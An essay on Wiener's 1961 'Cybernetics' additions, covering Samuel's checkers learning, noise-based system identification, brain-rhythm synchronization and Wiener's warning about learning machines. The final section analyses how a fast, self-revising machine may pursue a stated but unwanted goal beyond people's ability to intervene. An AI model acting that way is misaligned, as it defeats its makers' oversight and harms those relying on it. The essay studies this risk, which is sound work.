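# Norbert Wiener's 1961 edition of "Cybernetics" and its learning machines

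## What did Wiener add in 1961, and how did the checkers program he relied on learn?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the field its name and its first book, *Cybernetics* (1948). Its central idea is feedback, which means using information about the results of an action to correct the action. In Wiener's example, a person picking up a pencil does not consciously contract each muscle in turn. The nervous system continually receives information about how far the hand still has to go, and the movement reduces that distance. A ship's steering engine similarly reduces the gap between the positions of the wheel and the tiller. If the correction comes too abruptly or too late, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots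 further, and the mechanism swings out of control.

In 1961 Wiener reissued the book with two new chapters. He recalled in the new preface that the statistical view of information and control had been novel, and perhaps even shocking, thirteen years earlier. Engineers now took it so much for granted that he worried the book "may seem trite and commonplace". He wanted to correct misprints and a few mistakes, but his main reason for revising the book was that he thought the interesting questions had changed. Some of them concerned non-linear systems, in which the response to two inputs together differs from the sum of the responses to each. Earlier electrical engineers had broken signals into sine waves, worked out what a circuit did to each wave and added up the results, which works only when the circuit is linear. Wiener compared attempts to extend this method to the last days of Ptolemaic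 astronomy, when astronomers kept adding epicycles. His other new interest was learning machines, which use experience to change how they work so that they do better by a set criterion.

Chapter IX, "On Learning and Self-Reproducing Machines", is about machines that learn and machines that copy themselves. Chapter X, "Brain Waves and Self-Organizing Systems", is about the electrical rhythms of the brain and how they might settle on common frequencies. Wiener's main example of learning was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had described it in July 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

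Wiener and Samuel had disagreed in print before the new edition appeared. On 27 December 1959 Wiener lectured on learning machines at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago. *Science* published an adapted version on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, in which Wiener warned that a fast learning machine may pursue a goal its makers stated but did not want. Samuel replied in the same journal that September. In the second edition of *Cybernetics*, published in 1961, Wiener cited Samuel's 1959 paper twice but did not mention the reply. He covered much of the same material for general readers in a short book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964).

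### Playing from theory and playing from experience

Games suited Wiener's purpose because it is clear who has won. He began with the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games, which works backwards from the end of a game. On the last move, a player wins if a winning move exists and otherwise tries to draw. One move earlier, the opponent chooses whatever prevents that win, and so on back to the opening position. A person can carry this reasoning all the way through for ticktacktoe, which gives a complete theory of the game, with a known best reply to every move. Wiener remarked that a game loses all interest once somebody has worked it out this way.

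Checkers and chess had no such theory. Samuel estimated that fully exploring checkers would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

Players therefore rely on experience, and Wiener thought that in many contests they would be right to do so even if they could calculate further. Assuming a perfect opponent makes a player cautious. In Wiener's account, Nelson could be bold because he knew from the record that the continental fleets lacked the British navy's years at sea, and Napoleon could count on the Austrian commanders in Italy to be rigid. Both would have lost their advantage by planning against an ideal enemy. The history only illustrates the argument, but the logic is sound as far as it goes. Playing as if the opponent were perfect guarantees a minimum result, and a player who knows the other side's habits can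 often do better. Wiener said less about the risk that a player who misreads those habits will do worse than the minimum.

Wiener observed that chess books already draw on experience, since the values they give for each piece, for mobility and for command of the board come from games between strong players. A machine can use the same values as numerical weights. But if the weights never change, the machine has what he called a rigid personality. Someone playing it by mail, unaware that the opponent was a machine, would notice that it always made the same move in the same position, and that a trick that worked once worked every time.

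His remedy was to add second-order programming, which uses a much longer stretch of the past to revise first-order programming, the rule that chooses each action. *God and Golem, Inc.* defines a learning system as one whose principle for transforming incoming messages into outgoing ones is adjusted to improve performance by a criterion of merit. Wiener found the pattern in animals too. A cobra fighting a mongoose makes each dart separately, while the mongoose times its feints earlier and earlier against the snake's rhythm until it can bite safely. In the 1960 article Wiener added a further level, at which a chess player judges how much of the past is still relevant, since old games lose their value as theory develops. He likened the levels to Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of classes, classes of classes and so on, and thought it futile to look for a policy that was best at all levels at once.

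Wiener claimed that his own war work already had this two-level form. In September 1940, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of American war research, to offer his services (Najafi and Galison, 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). He spent the next few years on a device for predicting where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. His report of December 1942, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, dealt with heavy guns firing at long range, especially at planes in roughly level flight. Prediction was worth trying because a pilot cannot dodge freely. Too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, and under fire he tends to fly as he was trained.

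In a simplified form, the predictor computes

predicted position = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

where the x's are the plane's most recent observed positions and the a's are fixed weights. That is the first-order rule, and it is linear. Choosing the weights is the second-order task: take the records of many flights and find the a's that make the average squared error as small as possible. This step is non-linear. Doubling every position in the records leaves the best weights exactly as they were, whereas a linear operation would have doubled its result.

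The claim that learning machines are "as old as cybernetics itself" is somewhat overstated. In the preface Wiener said that a mathematician could work out the weights from the statistics, and that it was also "perfectly possible to devise a computer" which would gather the statistics and set the weights itself. Only the second is a learning machine, because a predictor whose weights were calculated beforehand by an engineer does not change how it works. The idea of a learning machine does appear in the 1948 text, where Wiener wrote that an automaton's rules of operation could change with the data it had received, and that this was "not unlike the process of learning". The chess machine he sketched at the end of that book did not learn, but Samuel's program gave him a working example of a machine that did.

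### How Samuel's program chose a move

Samuel worked on checkers in his spare time. He had a program playing on an IBM computer in 1952 and a learning version in 1955, which he demonstrated on television in February 1956. The 1959 paper describes a later version for the IBM 704.

On its turn, the program listed every legal move, then every reply to each, then every answer to those replies. Samuel measured the depth of this look-ahead in plies, a ply being one move by one side. The program always looked ahead a minimum number of plies, usually three. It looked further if a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces means little. It stopped at 20 plies regardless, because it had run out of memory for the moves. Samuel generally limited it to about 30 seconds a move.

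Where a line of play stopped, the program scored the position with what Samuel called a scoring polynomial, a weighted sum of features:

score = (piece advantage) + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each feature f compares the two sides on one measure, such as the number of squares a side could move to, the number of kings it has on eight central squares, or the number of its pieces that stand between two empty squares on a diagonal. For piece advantage, Samuel valued kings and ordinary men in a ratio of three to two and arranged the sum to favor even trades for the side that was ahead. He did not let the program alter this term because it defined the task. With its sign reversed, the program would have played to give its pieces away.

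The program worked backwards from the positions it had scored. It chose the best move for itself on its own turns and assumed the reply that was worst for it on the opponent's turns, since it could not count on the opponent's help to reach the highest score. The resulting value for the starting position is the backed-up score. This method applies von Neumann's reasoning, but stops after a few moves and uses an estimate in place of the game's final result.

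### Rote learning

Samuel tried two ways of improving on this. In the simpler one, rote learning, the program stored positions it had met in play along with their backed-up scores. If a three-ply search reached a stored position whose score came from its own three-ply search, the program got the benefit of looking six plies ahead along that line while searching only three. It then stored the new result, which a later game could build on.

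With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so every move led to a stored win and the program had no basis for choosing a move that made progress. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for each ply it was passed back, so that a near win outranked a distant one. The program also deleted stored positions that grew too old, halving a position's age each time it was used. By 1959 it had stored more than 53,000 positions, and Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many before its play in the middle of the game improved much.

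Rote learning extended the lookahead behind the program's estimates, but the polynomial that scored positions stayed fixed, with only four terms. Samuel had picked this polynomial by comparing several candidates with the moves in published master games.

### Learning by generalization

In the second method, Samuel had the program play itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha could adjust its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game.

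Alpha needed a standard for adjusting its weights, but few moves decide a game immediately, and the only measure of a position was the polynomial that needed improving. Samuel's solution relied on the fact that a score obtained by looking ahead is usually more trustworthy than one calculated directly from the board, even when both use the same weights. Alpha saved the score of each position it met. On its next turn, it looked ahead to calculate a backed-up score for the new position and subtracted the saved score. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the earlier score had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in Alpha's favor deserved more weight relative to those that had counted against it. If delta was negative, the earlier score had probably been too high, and the weights needed the opposite adjustment. Samuel's aim was to make the score for the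 current position "look like that calculated for the terminal board position" of the most likely line of play.

The program applied these corrections indirectly. For each feature it kept a correlation coefficient, a running measure of how often the sign of that feature's contribution had matched the sign of delta. In slightly rearranged form, Samuel's update is

new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

where s is +1 if the signs matched and −1 if they did not. N began at 16 and rose in steps to 256 as the feature saw more use, so early evidence moved C quickly and later evidence moved it slowly. The feature with the largest C received a preset maximum weight, and the rest followed in powers of two: if one coefficient was at least n times another but less than n + 1 times, its weight was 2ⁿ times as large.

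Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pieces are level and the polynomial has only two adjustable features, mobility with weight 8 and center control with weight 2. Alpha leads by two in mobility and trails by three in the center, so the position scores 8 × 2 + 2 × (−3) = 10, and Alpha saves that number. After Alpha moves and Beta replies, Alpha looks ahead and finds two candidate moves. The first leads to a score of 16 or 21, depending on Beta's answer, and the second to 9 or 30. Beta would choose the lower score in each case, so Alpha prefers the first move and its backed-up score is 16. Delta is 16 − 10 = +6. Samuel normally ignored any delta smaller than the average weight in use, which here is 5, so this one counts. With N at 16, the two features change as follows.

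| Feature | Contribution to saved score | C before | C after | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | +16 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 8 | 8 |
| Center control | −6 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 2 | 1 |

The ratio of the two coefficients has risen from 2 to 3.5, so mobility now outweighs center control by eight to one instead of four to one. Under the new weights, the earlier position scores 8 × 2 + 1 × (−3) = 13, closer to the look-ahead score of 16.

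In practice the weights could differ widely. Samuel printed the leading terms as they stood after 42 games. The top term, with a coefficient of 0.45, had a weight of 2¹⁸, and three terms with coefficients of 0.19 had weights of 2⁸. The top weight was 1,024 times as large as those three, but under the rule in his text it would have been only 4 times as large. The program he ran at that stage seems to have used a steeper rule than the one he described.

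The program also changed which features it used. Besides piece advantage, it had 38 features, with 16 active and 22 in reserve. After each move, it gave a mark to the active feature with the lowest correlation. A feature with eight marks moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and the one at the top replaced it. Samuel had written the whole list of features himself because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent them. In his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he blamed that list of features for the plateau this kind of learning soon reached.

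The first trials were unsteady. At least 20 different features held the top weight at some point in the first 28 games. Earlier still, Samuel had saved the score that Alpha used to pick its move, when he should have recomputed it after correcting the weights. The weights then oscillated, and he compared the effect to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop. It is the fault of Wiener's steering engine, turning up in a program that adjusts itself. Another trouble came from weak opponents. A positive delta might mean only that the other side had blundered, so in a second series of games he made the program respond more cautiously to positive deltas than to negative ones. (In the illustration, the later rule would have altered only the center coefficient, and the weights would have come out the same.)

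### Where Wiener's account departs from Samuel's

Wiener described a different procedure in his 1961 preface. The machine plays for a while with fixed weights, then looks for the weighting of the features that best reproduces the results, with a win counted as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw perhaps as ½. With the squared-error measure that Wiener used for his predictors, this would be an ordinary regression of results on features. In Chapter IX the machine reweights the features "every few games", going back over all the games in its memory. The 1960 article and *God and Golem, Inc.* describe essentially the same procedure, and the latter gives an example in which the weights for command, mobility and number of pieces might be 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4.

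Samuel's 1959 paper describes nothing like that. His generalization program learned while it played. A game averaged 68 moves, 34 to a side, and about 20 of them led to changes in the polynomial. The program used the result of a game only afterwards, to check the weights as a whole. If Alpha won, Beta took over its polynomial (in the second series Alpha needed a majority of wins). If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, to jolt it off what was presumably the wrong track. Wiener credited the checkers work jointly to Samuel and Satosi Watanabe, also of IBM, so he may have been blending two projects, but he did not say so.

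Wiener also left out the look-ahead. His machine weighs the legal moves and takes the one with the highest total. Samuel's program applied von Neumann's rule several plies deep on every move and learned from the backed-up scores. Wiener's 1960 article was therefore wrong about Samuel's program when it said that von Neumann's theory has "no very close relation" to the way game-playing machines operate. The chess machine in the 1948 edition of *Cybernetics* is closer to Samuel's program, since it searches two or three moves ahead and assumes the opponent's best reply. Samuel's program is roughly that machine with learning added.

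The two-level scheme still roughly holds after the correction. Samuel's program had one process that chose moves and another that revised the weights used to choose them, although the second ran alongside the first and kept running averages rather than the archive of games Wiener imagined. The criterion for adjusting the weights changes more. Wiener's machine would fit its weights directly to winning, whereas Samuel's program fitted them to its own later estimates, which can agree with one another without having anything to do with good play. Samuel recognized this in a footnote, giving the example of a program that only counted the squares on the board and so always predicted its later estimates correctly. He relied on the fixed piece-advantage term to prevent this. That term makes the problem less likely, but adjustable features that happen to track the piece count could in principle offset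 it. The standard that Alpha improved against, move by move, was therefore largely Samuel's own judgment that a player with more pieces is usually winning.

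## How did Wiener think machines could copy and organize themselves?

Wiener moved from learning to reproduction in Chapter IX because he saw them as two ways of adapting. An animal that learns adjusts to its surroundings within its own lifetime, which Wiener called ontogenetic learning. Animals that reproduce pass on inborn behavior with small variations, and natural selection preserves the variations that help, so a lineage can adjust even if no individual learns anything. He called this phylogenetic learning. Birds, in his account, depend mostly on inheritance, and they fly, court and build nests correctly the first time. He overstated this, since many songbirds learn their songs from adults. Humans depend mostly on individual learning, and Wiener thought much of human evolution had gone into making it possible.

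Samuel's program already adapted in the first way. For reproduction, Wiener considered a broad class of machines called transducers, which turn an input signal into an output signal. Amplifiers are transducers, and so is his wartime aircraft predictor. He described how to make one transducer copy another's behavior without knowing how the original worked inside.

### Random noise as a test signal

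Engineers could already do this for linear circuits, by measuring how a circuit changed the size and timing of a sine wave at each frequency. But sine waves were not an adequate test for non-linear circuits, the kind that interested Wiener.

Wiener used random noise instead. An electric current consists of separate electrons arriving at irregular intervals, and this irregularity, called the shot effect, becomes a usable signal once it is strong enough. Several manufacturers sold noise generators. Wiener regarded noise as a universal test input because, given enough time, it will come as close as anyone likes to any other signal. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he added that noise carries as little information as a signal can, so any pattern in the output must come from the device. Waiting for noise to imitate one particular long signal could take extremely long, but some convenient algebra made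 the idea practical.

The device to be copied is the black box, whose inner structure is unknown. It is compared with a set of white boxes, each built to a known plan to perform one simple operation. The same noise goes into all the boxes. The black box's output is multiplied from moment to moment by each white box's output, and the average of the product shows how much of that white box's operation the black box contains. This average is the white box's coefficient. The sum of all the white boxes' outputs, each multiplied by its coefficient, imitates the black box.

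A small example shows why this works. Suppose the black box computes

y = 2x + 3x²

where x is the input at that instant, and the experimenter does not know the formula. Let x be noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For such noise the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ are 0, 1, 0 and 3. Three white boxes put out 1, x and x² − 1.

| White box | Average of its output times y | Average of its output squared | Coefficient |
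|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| x | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x² − 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Each coefficient is the second column divided by the third. (Wiener scaled his white boxes beforehand so that this division was unnecessary.) The copy is then

3 + 2x + 3(x² − 1) = 2x + 3x²

which is the black box's formula.

The method depends on the −1 in the third white box. With plain x² the coefficients would again come out as 3, 2 and 3, and the copy would be 3 + 2x + 3x², which is too high by 3 everywhere. This happens because the box that puts out 1 and the box that puts out x² overlap, so both pick up the same constant. Wiener chose white boxes that are orthogonal, which means the product of any two of their outputs averages zero when the input is noise. Each coefficient can then be measured separately.

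A limited set of white boxes gives only an approximation, which can do well on noise and still be badly wrong for a rare, large input. If the black box computed x³, the same three boxes would produce the copy 3x, their best fit as judged by the average squared error under noise. For an input of 5, this copy gives 15 instead of 125. Gaussian noise of this strength rises above 5 about once in 3.5 million independent readings, so such errors barely affect the averages.

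Strictly speaking, the averages should run over every possible stretch of noise. Wiener relied on the ergodic theorem, by which the average over one long run gives the same answer with probability 1. The equipment then only had to add, multiply and average voltages, and a capacitor can do the averaging. Each measured average could adjust its white box directly, so nobody had to set the copy by hand. A bank of white boxes connected to a black box would settle into the black box's behavior by itself, much as Samuel's program adjusted its own weights.

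The example ignores that real devices also respond to past input. Wiener's white boxes first reduced the past to a set of numbers called Laguerre coefficients, each a weighted total of earlier inputs, with weights that eventually shrink toward zero as the inputs get older. They then combined these numbers through Hermite polynomials, a family that begins with 1, x and x² − 1. Combining ten such numbers up to the third degree requires 286 coefficients, and up to the fifth degree 3,003. Wiener admitted that the necessary multipliers cost more than he would have liked. Dennis Gabor of Imperial College London, who had a similar method, designed one that worked up to about 1,000 cycles per second. Wiener also excluded any black box that oscillates spontaneously, including the devices that Chapter X is about.

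Researchers later used noise mainly for analysis. In 1965 Y. W. Lee and Martin Schetzen of MIT eliminated the Laguerre circuits by multiplying the output by delayed copies of the noise. In 1972 Panos Marmarelis and Ken-Ichi Naka applied Wiener's theory to the catfish retina. They drove one layer of cells with an irregular electric current, recorded the nerve impulses further along, and obtained a model that predicted those impulses reasonably well. The part of Chapter IX's copying scheme that lasted is what engineers call system identification, which means building a model of a device from records of its input and output.

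### Is this reproduction?

In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener distinguished a pictorial image, which looks like the original, from an operative image, which does what the original does whether or not the two look alike. Pygmalion's statue was a pictorial image of the woman he imagined, and it became an operative image too when the gods brought it to life. The adjusted white box is an operative image of the black box. Someone far away who received its coefficients as a message could set up another white box. Wiener had toyed with the idea of sending a person by telegraph in this way, which he thought conceivable but hopelessly impractical.

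This meaning of "copy" is clear, but it leaves out most of what reproduction involves. Every component of the new machine exists before the copying starts, and the process only sets its controls. Imitation, or even learning, would be a more accurate name, and Wiener described the process in the preface as "working in, or learning".

John von Neumann had proved a stronger result than Wiener's. Wiener briefly granted that von Neumann had settled whether a machine could be complicated enough to reproduce itself, before turning to his own method. Von Neumann lectured on the problem from 1948, and his colleague Arthur Burks published the full design in 1966, after von Neumann's death. The design contains a constructor, which builds whatever machine a coded description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it. When the machine is given a description of itself,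 the constructor builds a second body and the copier supplies that body with its own copy of the description. Without the copier, the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. A chance change in the description passes to all later generations.

Von Neumann worked this out mathematically, on an imaginary grid of cells that could each be in any of 29 states. Like Wiener, he needed a ready-made medium, since the cells had to follow fixed rules. But his machine builds a complete working machine from blank cells, while Wiener's method has to start with one.

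Wiener partly made up the difference in 1964. Once a white box has copied a black box, another white box can copy it in turn, and this second copy matches the first in structure as well as function. Later copies inherit small copying errors, so the scheme has heredity and variation, but it has no equivalent of survival. People would still have to manufacture the blank white boxes, and a box that worked well would not leave more copies than one that worked badly. Without that difference in copying, the lineage does not learn, and that kind of learning was Wiener's reason for discussing reproduction.

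### A sharp frequency in the brain

Chapter X is about self-organizing systems, whose parts form a common pattern by affecting one another, without needing a blueprint. Wiener's example was the alpha rhythm, an electrical oscillation of the brain at about 10 cycles per second, which is prominent in people who are awake but resting with their eyes closed. Physiologists had recorded brain waves in ink and judged them by eye, so reading them had become, in Wiener's words, "more an art than a science".

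He replaced the trained eye with autocorrelation, which measures how well a signal matches a delayed copy of itself:

C(τ) = average over time of f(t) × f(t + τ)

Here f(t) is the voltage at time t and τ is the delay. For a steady rhythm of 10 cycles per second, a delay of a tenth of a second lines up each crest with the next one, and the average is high. A delay of a twentieth of a second lines up crests with troughs, and the average is strongly negative. Irregular activity stops matching itself after a short delay, but a rhythm with a precise frequency still matches itself at long delays. A Fourier transform, the calculation that breaks a curve into sine waves, turns C(τ) into the power spectrum, which shows how much of the signal's power lies at each frequency. Physics course notes from the University of Toronto call this relation the Wiener–Khinchin theorem.

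Researchers at MIT and the Massachusetts General Hospital stored the brain waves on magnetic tape. They played the tape past two reading heads a short distance apart, which produced the signal and a delayed copy, and multiplied the two electrically. The recording Wiener analyzed lasted 45 minutes, and the delays ran up to 20 seconds. Over 20 seconds, two rhythms a twentieth of a cycle per second apart drift out of step by a full cycle, so the method could separate frequencies that a person looking at an ink trace could not.

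The spectrum had a peak, most of it within a range of about a third of a cycle per second, and the power dropped sharply near 9.05 cycles per second. Wiener put the random error at no more than 2√(20/2700), about 0.17, or a sixth of the height of the peak. The drop was nearly total, much larger than this error, so it was probably not an accident of sampling. However, his calculation assumed a statistical model of the brain waves that he admitted was not exact, and the graph came from one person. A second recording of the same person four days later had a peak of about the same width.

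His explanation also needed a dip, with the power rising again on the far side, and he had much less evidence for that. Other curves showed signs of such a rise, but he called their details "of somewhat questionable reliability".

### Why the brain might need a clock

A rhythm with a sharp frequency can serve as an accurate clock. Computers use clocks for gating, which means holding signals back and releasing them together so that the machine can combine them. Wiener thought the brain might need something similar, since a nerve cell often fires only if enough impulses reach it within a very short interval.

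For evidence, Wiener turned to Donald Lindsley, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had studied the delay between a visual signal and the muscular response to it. The delay seemed to consist of a fixed part and two variable parts, each spread evenly over about a tenth of a second. A passenger who had to catch two trains, each running every tenth of a second, and who reached each platform at random would face the same pattern of waits. Wiener suggested that an impulse waits for one gate on its way into the central nervous system and for another on its way out to the muscles. The match with the period of the alpha rhythm is suggestive, but a stronger test would be to check whether reaction time depends on when in the alpha cycle the signal arrives.

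Later work has moved some way toward Wiener's view that the alpha rhythm has a function. According to *The alpha rhythm* (Jensen and Bonnefond, 2026), researchers believed for decades that it reflected rest or idling, but changed their minds in the 2000s after finding that alpha oscillations increase with cognitive demands. A rhythm that responds to mental work could be a clock, but it could also have a quite different function.

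### Frequencies that pull on one another

Wiener proposed that the brain contains many oscillators with natural frequencies near 10 cycles per second that pull one another's frequencies together. Oscillators at 9.9 and 10.1, for example, would both shift toward 10. This would produce a narrow line in the spectrum, with gaps on either side where the shifted frequencies used to be. Only a non-linear system can behave like this, because a linear one responds to an outside rhythm without changing its own natural frequency.

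Wiener knew that a light flickering about ten times a second gives the alpha rhythm a strong component at the flicker's frequency. The flicker could be pulling the rhythm toward its own frequency, or it could be producing a separate response that adds to the rhythm. He also described a German experiment in which people sat between a conducting floor and a metal plate hung from the ceiling, with an alternating voltage between them at about the alpha frequency. The people found it very disturbing. Wiener asked for the experiment to be repeated with better controls and simultaneous brain recordings.

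Wiener's best-understood analogy came from power stations. When several generators feed the same line in parallel, one that starts to run fast takes on more than its share of the load, which slows it down, and one that runs slow takes on less. The group therefore holds its frequency more accurately than any generator's own governor could. When early engineers connected generators in series, the frequencies moved apart, and the system was too unstable to use unless the machines were joined mechanically. Whether oscillators settle on a common frequency thus depends on how they are connected, and Wiener did not know how the supposed oscillators in the brain were connected.

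He also proposed an experiment on fireflies. He had heard that some species in Southeast Asia flash in unison, and suggested exposing fireflies to a regularly flashing lamp to see whether they would adopt its rhythm. Later researchers tried this, and the fireflies did. The mathematician Steven Strogatz reviewed the results in *Norbert Wiener's Brain Waves* in 1994. Fireflies of the species *Pteroptyx malaccae* can flash almost exactly in time with a light whose frequency differs from their own by up to 15%. When the light stops, they keep its frequency for several flashes before drifting back to their own. Another species, *Pteroptyx cribellata*, matches the frequency but lags behind a fast light and runs ahead of a slow one.

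Strogatz credits Wiener with being the first to propose studying the collective behavior of biological oscillators, but calls his mathematical attempt awkward and says it led nowhere. In 1967 the biologist Arthur Winfree made the problem manageable by describing each oscillator only by its phase, meaning how far it has got through its cycle, and letting each one respond to the combined rhythm of all the others. He found that if the natural frequencies are too widely spread for the strength of the coupling, each oscillator keeps its own rhythm, but below a critical spread a group of them suddenly synchronizes, rather like water freezing.

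In 1975 the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto found a version that he could largely solve on paper:

rate of change of θᵢ = ωᵢ + (K/N) × [sin(θ₁ − θᵢ) + … + sin(θ_N − θᵢ)]

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, ωᵢ is its natural frequency, N is the number of oscillators and K is the strength of the coupling. An oscillator slightly ahead of another speeds the other up, and is itself slowed down. Synchronization begins at

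K = 2 / (π g(0))

where g(0) is the density of natural frequencies at the center of their distribution. A wider spread lowers g(0) and raises the threshold. If the natural frequencies follow a bell curve, the coupling has to exceed about 1.6 times their standard deviation.

Above the threshold, the oscillators near the middle all run at one frequency, while those further out keep drifting. A graph of their frequencies has a sharp central line rising out of a dip, much like the sketch of the alpha rhythm that Wiener published in 1958. Strogatz wrote that the spectrum had "almost been explained in a mathematical sense - but not quite". Kuramoto's argument contained steps that mathematicians had not yet justified. Also, the graph shows the number of oscillators at each frequency, while Wiener's spectrum showed electrical power.

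A more basic problem is that the spectrum itself may not be real. Strogatz advised taking Wiener's experimental claims "with a grain of salt". Wiener habitually described results without showing or citing the data, and the 1961 graph is the only exception Strogatz found. He also knew of nobody who had replicated the results. Kuramoto's model shows that frequency pulling could produce a line rising from a dip, but not that human brains produce one. Similar rhythms also don't guarantee synchrony. Strogatz notes that the cells of the body divide out of step with one another all the time.

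### Genes and infrared light

Wiener applied the idea of attracting frequencies to heredity. A gene or a virus makes copies of itself out of smaller molecules, and he suggested that the pattern to be copied might lie in the frequencies of its radiation, perhaps in the infrared. A virus could then emit oscillations that helped the surrounding material form more of the same virus. To test this, he proposed measuring which frequencies a large quantity of tobacco mosaic virus absorbs and emits, then shining light of those frequencies on growing virus to see whether more of it forms.

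Wiener labeled this tentative, but it was already behind the biology of its day. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick had proposed that DNA consists of two paired strands, in which the base adenine fits thymine and guanine fits cytosine, so each strand can serve as a template for a new partner. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed that when bacteria copy their DNA, each new molecule contains one old strand and one new one. In 1961 Wiener still called the template explanation "largely a figure of speech".

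In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener reported that biochemists had told him this process was well understood and had nothing to do with his machines. He conceded that the details differed. But he held that the double spiral was an incomplete account without a process that brings the right molecules to the right place, and that radiation might provide that process. He also thought it was as dangerous to reject an analogy without proof as to assert one on weak evidence.

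Wiener was right that a template does not copy itself just by having the right shape. The missing process turned out to be ordinary chemistry. The building blocks of DNA reach the exposed strand through random thermal motion, and DNA polymerase, an enzyme that Arthur Kornberg's laboratory discovered in the 1950s, joins on the ones that fit.

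## Why did Wiener think a learning machine could work against its makers' wishes?

Wiener developed his warning about learning machines over more than ten years. In 1949 he wrote an essay for the *New York Times*, which did not print it at the time. In a passage later quoted by Vice, he argued that any independence people give a learning machine is also "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) saw the main danger in how people would use machines. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, had imagined a machine that could govern states. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control by itself, but worried that some people would use it to control the rest. By 1960 he thought the machine itself contributed more to the danger, and he could point to a checkers program that beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

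### The argument step by step

The 1960 article starts from a common opinion, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people inferred that a machine must always remain under human control, because someone can step in at any time and change what it is doing. Wiener rejected both the opinion and the inference. In numbered form, his argument runs:

1. Machines can do things that their designers did not foresee.
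2. Machines can act faster than people can judge their actions.
3. When a program revises itself, its designer and operator lose sight of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions.
4. To stop a machine in time, people need to know that it has become dangerous, and they also need a way to stop it.
5. A machine carries out the goal its makers stated, which may differ from the goal they wanted.
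6. Therefore, if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they must make sure beforehand that they have given it the goal they really want.

Wiener cited the checkers program as evidence that machines can surprise their designers. People who had played against it reported original tactics, and he saw originality even in how it weighted its features, although the list of features was fixed. He allowed that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but this could take years or generations, and by then the machine will have finished its task. The machine doesn't have to be cleverer than a person for people to respond too late, just as a driver who understands what a wall is may still hit it before reacting.

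Wiener treated human control as a form of feedback, so it depends on information. He compared paralysis, which prevents a person from moving, with locomotor ataxia. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but cannot stand up because he gets no reliable signals about the position of his body and the tensions in it. An operator who has a working off switch but does not know when to use it is like the patient with ataxia.

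In the article's best-known sentence, Wiener wrote that if we use a machine with whose operation "we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", we had better be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one "which we really desire". The warning is limited to machines we cannot efficiently interfere with. Wiener said we might be unable to interfere because the action is so fast and irrevocable that we lack the data to intervene before it is complete. Irrevocability matters as much as speed. A checkers program also works faster than anyone can follow, but the worst it can do is lose, and the players can set up the board again.

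Given that condition, the conclusion needs only the premise about stated goals. Most of the other premises are reasons to expect that the condition will often hold. Speed and hidden steps can each make it hold by depriving people of the information they need to stop the machine. Unforeseen behavior removes a different protection, because designers who could predict everything a machine would do would notice a badly stated goal before switching it on. The argument therefore does not require a machine that learns, although learning makes both surprises and hidden steps more likely.

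If people can intervene in time, a badly stated goal is an ordinary mistake. They can see that the results are wrong, stop the machine and restate the goal, and the only harm is what happened before they stopped it. The machine still follows its goal literally, but its makers don't have to state it correctly the first time. How worrying Wiener's argument is therefore depends on how often people can't intervene in time, and on that point he relied mostly on stories and imagined cases.

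### What the examples show

In the simplest of Wiener's examples, a factory owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. He goes bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles, and learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Output was a good proxy for profit only while customers wanted the bottles. The factory does not learn or do anything original, and speed is hardly the problem when the owner has six months to act. He just gets the relevant information late. The example shows well how a stated goal can diverge from the goal behind it. It is weak evidence that people cannot interfere, because an owner who checked his warehouse once a week would have avoided bankruptcy.

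Wiener took the sorcerer's apprentice from Goethe's poem, in which a boy uses a spell to make a broom fetch water and then cannot stop it. Wiener told the story to illustrate not knowing when to turn a machine off, which it does not fit very well. The boy can see the water rising but lacks the spell to stop the broom, so his trouble is closer to paralysis than to ataxia. Wiener more usefully added that if the boy had had to search his master's library for the spell, he might have drowned before finding it. A way of stopping the machine is no help if it takes longer to find than the disaster takes to happen. When Wiener retold the story in Chapter IX, he included the moment when the boy breaks the broom in two and both halves go on fetching water, which shows that a hasty attempt to interfere can also make things worse.

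*The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, is the clearest case of a goal being carried out literally. A father who owns a magic paw wishes for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works brings him £200 and the news that machinery has killed the son. The father gets exactly what he asked for, but he hadn't thought to add that he didn't want the money if it meant his son's death, and hardly anyone would. He then wishes his son back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He has to use his last wish to send the ghost away.

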